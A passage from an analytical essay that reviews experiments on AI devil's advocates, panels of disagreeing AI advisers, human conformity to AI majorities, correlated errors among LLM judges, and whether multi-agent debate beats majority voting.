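The evaluator's instructions were to raise the devil's advocate score when people agreed quickly without objecting, and to lower it when they were already arguing, had just begun the discussion, or had recently heard a challenge. The last step deals with the lag that had made Chiang's challenger sound out of touch.

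In some groups everybody saw the agent's messages, while in others each member had an assistant whose messages nobody else saw. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A.

| | No AI | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups correct | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Members who saw a summary | – | 98% | 100% |
| Members who saw a devil's advocate message | – | 56% | 76% |
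| Members who saw a nudge | – | 22% | 59% |
| Privately held facts about candidate A that came up | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Córdova and colleagues pooled both AI conditions and found that the odds of a correct consensus were 2.69 times as high with the AI as without it (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 5.64). The true effect could be modest or very large, but it is unlikely to be zero.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of dissent, because every group with an AI got one that could summarise, nudge and argue, and no group got one that could only argue. There are reasons to suspect that much of the effect came from the summaries. Nearly everyone saw one, and the prompt asked for the summaries to list how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. The candidate with the most exceptional ratings was by definition the right choice, so these counts were close to a running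 score for each candidate.

Other results also suggest that challenging the group was not the main reason decisions improved. Groups with a shared assistant saw more devil's advocacy than groups with private ones but did no better, although the two conditions also differed in other ways. With either kind of AI, there were about 60% more messages of agreement, which would be surprising if the AI helped mainly by interrupting agreement. The odds of a unanimous vote were also more than four times as high in groups with an AI. A group that split two to one for the right candidate counted as a failure, so some of the improvement may have come from groups that would otherwise have split.

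The devil's advocate may still have helped by keeping a group talking long enough for the scoreboard to fill up. The members had reason to disagree from the start, because their initial information favoured three different candidates, and the agent's task was to stop them dropping that disagreement too soon. Testing each intervention in a separate condition would show whether the devil's advocate contributed, and these conditions would not be difficult to run.

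The agent also had more information than a real one would. Córdova and colleagues stress that it wasn't given the candidates' ratings or the right answer, which is true and makes the result more striking. But the shared assistant's prompt listed the attributes each member had private information on, such as mentorship and teaching for one person. In the library, no one can tell an agent in advance that the branch manager is the one who knows about visitors who can't use a touchscreen.

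### Groups in which one member has less power

The groups so far consisted of strangers with equal standing. In most workplaces, some people control others' pay, and an agent with nothing to lose might be able to raise the doubts that a junior person won't. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups had two tasks, choosing an employee to promote and choosing a contractor to hire. The briefing steered seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. In one of the two tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o posted a polite counterargument after about every eight messages.

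Juniors and seniors both liked the AI challenger. On a seven-point scale, juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.92 to 4.68, and their satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Their sense that they could safely speak up rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but not significantly. One junior was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion. One senior found the agent a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignored it.

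*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design from the same research group. A junior who disagrees can write to the agent privately. The agent rewords the message and posts it as its own opinion, mixed in with counterarguments it has generated, so that the seniors can't tell that anyone in the group disagrees. This looks like an elegant answer to the problem of contrived dissent, because the objection is real and the person who raised it is protected.

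It backfired. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report results for 96 people in 24 groups. Every group did one task without AI, and then half the groups used the agent that only made counterarguments and half used the one that also relayed the junior's messages. (The order varied.)

| Juniors' average ratings, out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI relays the junior's view |
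|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The interviews explain why. Juniors expected their view to carry more weight if the AI voiced it, but the seniors dismissed it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," said one senior. Unlike a junior who argues openly and loses, one who speaks through the AI has not been heard and cannot defend the argument. They see it fail and may conclude that speaking openly would have been unwise. Speaking through the AI also gave juniors more to do, since they had to decide what to tell it and then wait up to eight messages for it to speak.

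This unfortunately resembles Nemeth's finding that people are less persuaded by an argument when they know the speaker was assigned to make it. The relay made authentic dissent look contrived. The comparison is loose because nobody gave the seniors the same message under a human name, which would be an excellent next experiment.

The more favourable results for plain counterarguments call for some caution. The juniors' safety score with counterarguments and its standard deviation are the same in both papers, so the 2026 results very probably include the 2025 groups rather than replicate them. The samples were also small, with only 12 juniors using each version of the agent.

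The value of the higher satisfaction is also unclear. Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues say that counterarguments left outcomes largely unchanged. The tasks had no right answer, so the seniors may have been right to insist. But if the result is the same, a junior's higher satisfaction shows only that the process was more pleasant, and an organisation could easily mistake that for a better decision. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a challenger works, and in Chiang's experiment the most accurate groups were the least pleased with themselves.

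### People who don't budge

An AI challenger can improve a person's decision only if its challenge influences their thinking. In a 2026 experiment by Atamer and Pinto, the 482 adult participants did not significantly lose confidence when a chatbot disagreed with them, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

If that holds widely, people may dismiss a lone challenger before they weigh its arguments. They can decide that the one dissenting chatbot is wrong, which is often reasonable. The seniors who ignored the agent did much the same, as did the participants who let the devil's advocate carry on.

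The finding has limits as counter-evidence. A drop in confidence that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a real one. Confidence also differs from accuracy, and people who were right should stay confident. Designers need to know whether confidence falls more among people who were wrong than among people who were right, and an average over everyone can hide this difference. Persistence may also matter. Chiang's interactive challenger replied each time somebody defended the AI's prediction, and people who dealt with it came to rate their own performance lower.

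### An AI that checks a clinician's work

The largest test of an AI that questions people's decisions took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, and used a single AI tool rather than opposed agents. Penda worked with OpenAI on the tool, AI Consult, which reads the clinician's notes during a visit and leaves every decision to the clinician. It shows green if it finds no problems, yellow for something worth considering, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician has to look at before going on.

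A 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Physicians identified these errors by reading the records of a sample of visits, so the figures measure the quality of documented care, not whether patients recovered. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

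Unlike a devil's advocate, AI Consult isn't told to disagree. It shows green when the clinician's plan looks sound, so a red light carries information that an objection from Ma's devil's advocate could not. It also reviews work that a trained clinician has already done, so the clinician has formed a view before seeing the AI's feedback and usually knows enough to judge whether a warning makes sense. The groups predicting crime had no expertise and no way to check the AI's objections.

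The study doesn't show that this design works better than an opposed agent, because no clinic tried one. A tool that objects only when it detects a problem won't flag the errors it misses, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could reassure a clinician who had doubts. An agent told to look for the strongest case against every diagnosis might catch some of those errors, but it would also interrupt many correct diagnoses while other patients wait.

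## What do people do when several AI advisers disagree?

A panel of AI advisers is harder to ignore than a lone AI challenger, which is easy to dismiss as the odd one out. When decision-makers see each adviser's answer separately, as in Microsoft's Model Council, they learn how many advisers are on each side as well as what they argue. That count strongly influences people. When advisers visibly disagree, people resist bad advice more often, but they also resist good advice more often.

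### Three advisers helped, five did not

Tsuchiya and Baba ran the most complete experiment on this question, with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered alone, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers in turn, and answered again.

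The advisers were decision trees, simple statistical models that predict by checking one fact about a case after another. Tsuchiya and Baba trained them on 500 past cases and kept only the trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right. Every adviser was therefore 70% accurate, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o turned the three facts that weighed most in each prediction into a short explanation. No adviser was assigned a side, so the results show how people react to disagreement that arises on its own, not to a critic instructed to object.

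On their own, people were right about 64% of the time. In the income task, their final answers were right 70.6% of the time with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

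A majority of five advisers should have been right more often than a majority of three. If the advisers' errors were independent, the rates would be 84% and 78%. These advisers had learned from the same cases and surely shared some mistakes, so the real rates were probably lower, but a larger panel still shouldn't do worse than a smaller one.

People's final answers were more accurate than their first answers on all three tasks when the five advisers split four to one, but on none of the tasks when the split was three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba think that a near-even split left people confused and hesitant. Another possibility is that the advisers split three to two on the hardest cases, where following the majority would have helped little.

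The improvement after a four-to-one split is measured by comparing people's final answers with their first ones. It shows that hearing from four advisers who agreed helped, but not that the dissent did. The fifth adviser may have added to the improvement, had no effect, or made it smaller.

### A visible dissenter costs the majority more than one vote

The table shows how often people who disagreed with the panel's majority switched to the majority's answer, which is a more direct measure of the effect of dissent.

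| Advisers for and against | Majority's lead | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

There is a simple standard to compare this with. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the outset, and the advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. Then the odds that the majority is right are

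(0.7 / 0.3)^lead

where the lead is the number of advisers for the majority's answer minus the number against it. A lead of one makes the majority right 70% of the time, whether the vote is one to nil or three to two. A lead of three makes it right 93% of the time, and a lead of five 99%.

In every task, people followed a two-to-one majority less often than a single adviser, and a three-to-two majority less often still, although the lead was one adviser in each case. They also followed a four-to-one majority less often than three unanimous advisers. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a split is a sign of a hard case. But it means that adding advisers can make a panel less persuasive even when the majority's lead stays the same.

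The advice also changed people's confidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 6. In the income task, confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after three advisers agreed and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after they split. A three-to-two split among five advisers lowered it from 3.79 to 3.17. One dissenter among five had no significant effect on confidence in any task.

### When is dissent worth its cost?

The income task shows the trade most clearly. (When a panel is split, "advice" here means the majority's answer.)

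| Three advisers, income task | Unanimous | Split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to right advice (RAIR) | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Right at first, held firm against wrong advice (RSR) | 0.21 | 0.60 |

Disagreement among AI advisers reduced overreliance and increased underreliance by similar amounts. People who started with a right answer gave it up about four times in five when the whole panel was wrong, but only two times in five when one adviser dissented. People who started with a wrong answer nearly always accepted a unanimous panel's correction, but accepted it less than half the time when one adviser dissented.

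Whether that is a good bargain depends on q, the share of disagreements in which the panel is right. By the accuracy formula in the first section, dissent helps overall only if

(1 − q) × gain in RSR > q × loss in RAIR

which rearranges to

q < gain in RSR / (gain in RSR + loss in RAIR)

Here RSR rises by 0.39 and RAIR falls by 0.44, so q has to be below 0.39/0.83, or about 0.47.

This is a strict condition. On a two-option question, the person and the panel score the same when they agree, so whichever is more accurate overall must be right in more than half of their disagreements. If q is below 0.47, the panel is therefore less accurate than the person reading its advice. On these figures, a visible dissenter helps only people who are already better at the task than the panel.

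The same calculation, which compares a split panel with a unanimous one of the same size, gives different thresholds for the other tasks and panels.

| Dissent helps if q is below | 2–1 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Reoffending | 0.59 | never | 0.36 |
| Dating | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The three-to-two column is the most consistent. A split that close helps only if the panel is a good deal worse than the person. The other two columns vary too much to support a rule. The "never" entry is there because both measures were lower after a four-to-one split than after a unanimous vote, though the drop in RSR could easily be noise.

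These thresholds are illustrations, not estimates of a dissenter's effect. The advisers agreed on easier cases and split on harder ones, so the two columns of rates come from different questions. Some rates also depend on very few decisions, because a unanimous panel of five was seldom wrong and people had few chances to resist wrong advice from it. A proper test would give everyone the same case but show the dissenter to only some of them.

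The scores that people actually achieved give dissent no more support. In the income task, 57% of disagreements with a unanimous panel of three ended correct, compared with 51% of disagreements with a split one. (Tsuchiya and Baba mark this difference as significant in a table but report no significant difference in the text.)

### Two reasons to follow a majority

Psychologists separate two kinds of conformity, which Deutsch and Gerard (1955) defined in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality, as when a library director thinks that five models can't all have misread the kiosk figures. Normative influence is the pull to meet other people's expectations, whatever one believes. The director is under this kind of influence if they suspect that all five models are wrong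 but feel foolish overruling them.

The classic demonstration of conformity comes from Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*. College students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, a task on which people working alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. When the experimenter had told everyone else in the room to give the same wrong answer, the students gave it too in 36.8% of cases. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, still found an error rate of 33% in Switzerland, and 25% even when they paid people for correct answers.

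Asch also varied the size of the majority. Participants erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. After that the effect levelled off, and 15 opponents produced no more errors than three.

Unanimity mattered more. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. To test whether this partner helped only by pointing to the truth, Asch used a dissenter who chose a line even further from the right one than the majority's choice. Errors still dropped, to 9%. A dissenter whose wrong answer was closer to the truth than the majority's had a smaller effect, cutting the majority's influence by about a third.

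A dissenter doesn't have to be right to weaken a majority's influence. Unanimity suggests to someone who disagrees that they must have missed something, and any dissent shows that the matter is open to doubt. Dissent also makes disagreeing less embarrassing, because the person is no longer the only one doing it.

Studies of AI panels have not yet included an equivalent of Asch's badly wrong dissenter. Tsuchiya and Baba's questions had only two answers, so when a person disagreed with the majority, the dissenting adviser always took the person's side. With three or more options, a dissenter could disagree with both the person and the majority. The reframer in the library example does this when it proposes evening staff instead of either kiosk plan. Asch's result suggests that this might make the director less attached to the majority's plan, even if the director rejects evening staff.

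In Asch's experiments, when a partner who had been giving right answers joined the majority halfway through, students conformed about as much as if they had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead made an excuse and left the room. An AI critic that concedes in front of the user may therefore leave the user less resistant to the other advisers than a critic that stops arguing.

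People conform much less when they write down their own answer first. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with 24 questions that the rest of the group answered wrongly. Students who wrote nothing down conformed on six or seven of them on average, while those who first wrote their answer on paper conformed on one to three. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all recorded a first answer, which may also have made them less likely to conform.

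### Can a group of chatbots apply social pressure?

Software probably exerts little normative influence, because chatbots can't exclude anyone from a friendship or think less of them afterwards. Experiments with robots gave mixed results. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity when robots merely stated their answers, but Salomons and colleagues did find it with a different version of Asch's task.

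*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 93 people who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots took the participant's side on one topic and unanimously opposed it on the other. A strength of the design is that everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, and only the number of chatbots presenting them varied.

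When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved about 0.5 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one agent moved slightly away from it. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one, even though people reported more pressure to agree with five. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents provoked reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to choose.

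People felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, but did not rate them as more informative. For the topic of self-driving cars, ratings of that pressure averaged 3.1 out of 7 with one agent and 3.8 with five. One participant compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents exert normative influence but not informational influence.

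I would not lean on that conclusion too heavily.

The agents' host sometimes announced that all the other agents agreed, which could have made people feel left out. People in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and within that group younger people reported more pressure, so age may explain part of the difference. When asked directly, only 6 of the 30 people who faced five agents said they had felt pressure. Neither topic has a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's judgement got better or worse.

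Tsuchiya and Baba conclude nearly the opposite, that people treated agreement among AI advisers as a sign of correctness. Their evidence for social pressure is weak. Average ratings of pressure never exceeded 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 and didn't rise consistently with panel size. Of 18 correlations between people's impressions of the advisers and their readiness to switch, three were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The researchers also gave the advisers faces, names and a chatty tone for another 88 people, but this changed neither accuracy nor reliance. People mostly seem to have counted votes, and a few participants described doing this.

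The type of question may explain the conflict. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people chat with three GPT-4o agents about a factual question and a question of values, for four rounds each. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, the two supporters switched to opposing the participant, one after the other.

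On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest, and became more confident early on, when all the AI advisers disagreed with them. They changed their opinions least when one adviser disagreed with them and two agreed. These differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values. People therefore seem to use agreement among advisers mostly as evidence about facts, as Tsuchiya and Baba suggest.

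Lee and Lee describe the lone opponent as a dissenter who slows people down and makes them think. But the majority in their experiment already agreed with the participant, so people had little reason to change their minds. The experiment did not test the situation Asch studied, in which one member of the group disagrees with a majority that opposes the participant. Some participants, though, discounted the agents on their side as "yes-men" and treated the opponent as more independent.

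By the last round, people who watched agents change sides were more confident than people who had faced one opponent throughout, as if each change were new evidence. Other viewers suspected that the changes were staged, and they resisted persuasion.

### Agreement reassures even when it means nothing

Agreement among good advisers is usually evidence that they are right, so it is reasonable to trust it. To test whether people trust it too much, researchers need a case in which agreement is unrelated to accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes such a case. In this experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and then from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones.

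The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Someone who knew this would have ignored whether the verdicts agreed.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographs and specifications agree** | | |
| Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
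| **Photographs and specifications disagree** | | |
| Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people saw that the two verdicts agreed, they followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, and caught a third fewer of its mistakes. Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect.

Accuracy still rose by 3.8 points when people saw the agreement, because they followed the AI more often and it was right three times out of four. They followed good advice 9.2 points more often and bad advice 12.5 points more often. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, showing agreement would reduce their accuracy.

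Disagreement had little effect here, which is puzzling given its large effect in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels. One likely reason is that people also saw the model's combined verdict. When the photographs and the specifications supported different answers, the verdict settled the matter for them, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to settle it themselves. If so, a system that shows a disagreement next to its own final recommendation may reassure people as agreement would, without making them as cautious as they should be. No one has tested a display that includes the final recommendation against one that leaves it out.

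The two verdicts on each car also came from the same model, so they could easily repeat the same error. People who saw them agree may have mistaken them for two independent opinions.

### People who ask for another opinion

In all these experiments, people got several opinions whether or not they wanted them. In the last of three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 336 people judged the sentiment of texts with an AI's recommendation and could request a second opinion if they wanted one. Those who requested at least one followed wrong advice less often than comparable people who never saw a second opinion, and they didn't reject right advice more often.

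Designers of panels would welcome this result, but it appeared only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. A disagreement is worth a closer look when it is rare, but a second opinion that constantly disagrees gives people a reason to distrust all the advice. People who ask for another opinion may also be more careful to begin with, and matching them with comparable people can't fully rule out that explanation.

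People may be more willing to hear disagreement than designers fear. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and then offered them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. The most popular choice, at 40%, was an adviser that argued from the person's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. People chose it more often than an adviser that shared their values and recommended the option those values seemed to favour. The preference weakened when people picked advisers for new tasks. The dilemmas also had no right answers, so the study could not measure accuracy. For the library director, such an adviser would accept that opening hours matter most and then argue that kiosks are the cheapest way to extend them.

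## When does disagreement among agents carry real information?

Two AI agents can disagree because they worked on a question separately and reached different answers, or because a developer told one of them to object. When separate answers conflict, at least one agent is wrong and the question is probably hard. A disagreement that the developer asked for shows only the best case for each side, and the developer can get one on any question, even if the answer is clear.

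Suppose an AI adviser recommends 100 plans, of which 20 are bad. If a critic attacks all 100, as Ma's devil's advocate would, a plan that draws an objection still has a 20% chance of being bad. Now suppose the critic can stay silent, and objects to 18 of the bad plans and 24 of the good ones. A plan that draws an objection then has an 18 in 42 chance of being bad, or 43%, and a plan that draws none has a 2 in 58 chance, or about 3%.

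An agent told to object can still say something useful, as the library critic did with the 55% figure. The director learns something from that figure but nothing from the fact that the critic objected.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how informative disagreement is among language models that answer separately. Nine models each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the most common answer was right 63.1% of the time.

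A split among independent answers is therefore a warning that the most common answer may be wrong, but a weak one. The models split on 681 of the 1,000 items, including 60% of those where the most common answer was right and 90% of those where it was wrong. Agreement was more informative, because it was about four times as common when that answer was right (40%) as when it was wrong (10%).

None of the experiments in this section, including Kohli's, had a human decision-maker. They measure the value of the agents' answers before a person reads them.

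### Nine models, about two votes

Agreement among the nine models is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Each model was right about two times in three, so with independent errors they would almost never all choose the same wrong answer. They did so on 29 items because their errors were correlated, meaning that several models made mistakes on the same cases.

To see how researchers measure this, take two models that are each wrong on 40 of 200 known cases, an error rate e of 0.2. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8 cases. Suppose both are wrong on 24, a share b of 0.12. For two models with the same error rate, the correlation between their errors is

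ρ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)) = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5

The value is 0 when the models fail together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always fail together.

The effective number of independent votes among n models is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent measurements divides their variance by n, but if every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as that. The effective number is how many independent measurements would give the same variance.

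With ρ = 0.44, nine models count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two independent votes. Adding more models hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

Kohli found a correlation of 0.44 on the last of these four tasks:

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes from nine models | Majority vote right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
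| The same task with other sentences | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier of two explanations | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two AI answers | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single model is a little unfair, since nobody can pick that model without an answer key. On the first task, the average model was right 67.5% of the time, so a person who didn't know which model to trust would have gained 4.5 percentage points by taking the majority's answer.

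"Two effective votes" describes how much averaging reduces noise and doesn't directly predict accuracy. To estimate how much accuracy the panel lost because its models weren't independent, Kohli simulated nine independent models with the same individual weaknesses. On the first task, their majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

Using models from different companies barely reduced their correlation. The nine models came from seven companies, and pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for pairs from the same one. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.46.

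Ambiguous questions can't be the main explanation for these shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the 100 people agreed, the nine models still gave only 2.67 effective votes, and the task with the most clear-cut answers gave the fewest. Some of the errors may not be real errors, though, because where people were closely divided, a "wrong" model may have sided with a large minority.

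Asking one model several times is worth even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by sampling the same model repeatedly to choose the better of two answers. The jurors' errors had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 for versions of Qwen3 and 0.664 to 0.706 for versions of MiniMax. By the formula, five jurors are worth less than 1.1 independent votes with Qwen3 and less than 1.4 with MiniMax.

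Yang and colleagues found that a formula assuming jurors were independent typically missed the real accuracy of juries of a single model by 8 or 9 percentage points, while one that included the correlation between jurors missed by less than 1. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independence would predict. The smallest Qwen3 model, which they use as an illustration, is a poor example. Its accuracy barely moved, from 46.3% with one juror to 48.2% with five, but it was wrong more often than right, so adding independent voters like it would lower a jury's accuracy.

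Giving models different roles doesn't make them independent either. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models mark students' answers right or wrong under six instructions, such as to be strict or to be lenient. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B varied by only 0.08 points. Telling a weaker model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to be lenient did change its verdicts, but lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%. The best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best model alone. Shared errors like these would also limit panels of AI judges that read a debate, such as Carro's.

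### Can discussion do better than a vote?

An obvious remedy for shared mistakes is to let the agents correct one another. In the usual version, each agent answers, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds, and the majority's final answer is used. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but it is a discussion, because nobody assigns the agents sides.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with a simple vote, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions.

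| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Majority vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Majority vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote was better on average, though not on every set of questions. With Qwen, for instance, discussion did about a point better in professional medicine. Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a theorem, which depends on these assumptions:

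- Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks answers at random in proportion to the weights.
- All agents start with the same weights.
- Every agent sees all the answers from the previous round, including its own.
- For each answer it sees, an agent adds one to that answer's weight, whatever reasons came with it.

Suppose five agents each have an urn with six red balls for the right answer and four blue balls for a wrong one. Each agent draws a ball, announces its colour and puts it back. Every agent then adds five balls to its urn to match the five announcements. On average three of the announcements are red, so the average urn now has nine red balls out of 15, and the share of red is still 60%.

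In general, let p be the right answer's share of the weight, A the total weight and N the number of agents. On average, pN of the N new balls are red, so

expected new share = (pA + pN) / (A + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Some discussions move towards the truth and others away from it, and on average the two cancel out.

A majority vote turns a small individual advantage into a larger one. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer, and each is still right 60% of the time, the group is also right only 60% of the time and loses the benefit of asking them separately.

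The weak point is the assumption that agents count answers and ignore reasons, since discussion is meant to exchange reasons. An agent that could tell a sound argument from an unsound one would move towards the truth. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds, which suggests these small models gained little from one another's reasons.

When agents that had found the right answer always kept it, Qwen's accuracy rose to about 83% after five rounds, but this method needs an answer key. A practical substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority's, reached about 76% after two rounds. That was better than ordinary discussion but slightly below the plain vote.

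### A reply based on diversity and confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem but change the conditions it assumes. Before the discussion, they draw ten answers from the model and keep the five that differ most, so that at least one agent is more likely to start with the right answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the five chosen answers included the right one on 91% of questions, compared with 79% for five random answers. They also train the agents to score their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and to consider the others' scores.

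A confident answer now adds more balls to the urn than a hesitant one. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected share of red balls rises. That condition fails when a model is overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues train the agents with rewards for giving high confidence scores to right answers and low ones to wrong answers.

With both changes, discussion beat a majority vote on all six sets of questions with both models, by 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points. But the vote had neither the extra training nor the ten answers to choose from. It is also unclear how much the confidence scores contributed. On the hardest questions, Llama was right 35.2% of the time with the scores and 35.0% with training that only taught it to pick good answers.

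Starting the agents with five answers picked for variety from a set of ten can mislead a person who reads them. Even if nine of the ten matched, the five would include the odd one out, making the model look less sure than it was. The reader would need to see all ten answers to correct for this.

Discussion can also improve accuracy without special training if the agents can check one another's reasoning. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth, knaves who lie and spies who do either. The agents discussed one character at a time to work out which type each was. On puzzles with four characters, the agents' average accuracy rose from 35% before the discussion to 77% after it, whereas under Choi's assumptions it would not have changed.

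A wrong solution to such a puzzle contradicts one of the clues, so another agent can point out the contradiction. Most practical questions can't be checked this way. Wu and colleagues also did not test agents that spent as long rethinking the puzzle alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra thinking.

Early disagreement predicted better results in these puzzles. When the agents started without a clear majority, they ended with about 8.5 percentage points more of the characters right, after allowing for difficulty, team size and starting accuracy. Agents that started in a wrong majority seldom switched to the right answer. One of the stronger models did so in 34% of such cases, and a weak one in under 4%.

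### How real disagreement disappears

Choi's theorem predicts that discussion leaves the average agent no worse off, but in some experiments it lowered accuracy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions and in seven on academic subjects, but rose in six on school maths. The largest change was a fall from 40% to 28%, but many were small enough to be chance.

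Agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not reduce the harmful switches.

When one of three agents gives in to the other two, the panel becomes unanimous without any new evidence. A person who sees only the final answers may then trust them too much, as participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study often did when the panel was unanimous but wrong.

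Agents can lose facts as well as dissent during discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) broke the background to 1,754 moral dilemmas and news issues into short factual statements and marked as critical those whose omission could change a reader's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position for or against, much as in the hidden-profile experiments. Over three rounds, the agents' positions converged. By the end, between about a fifth and nearly three-quarters of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model and topic.

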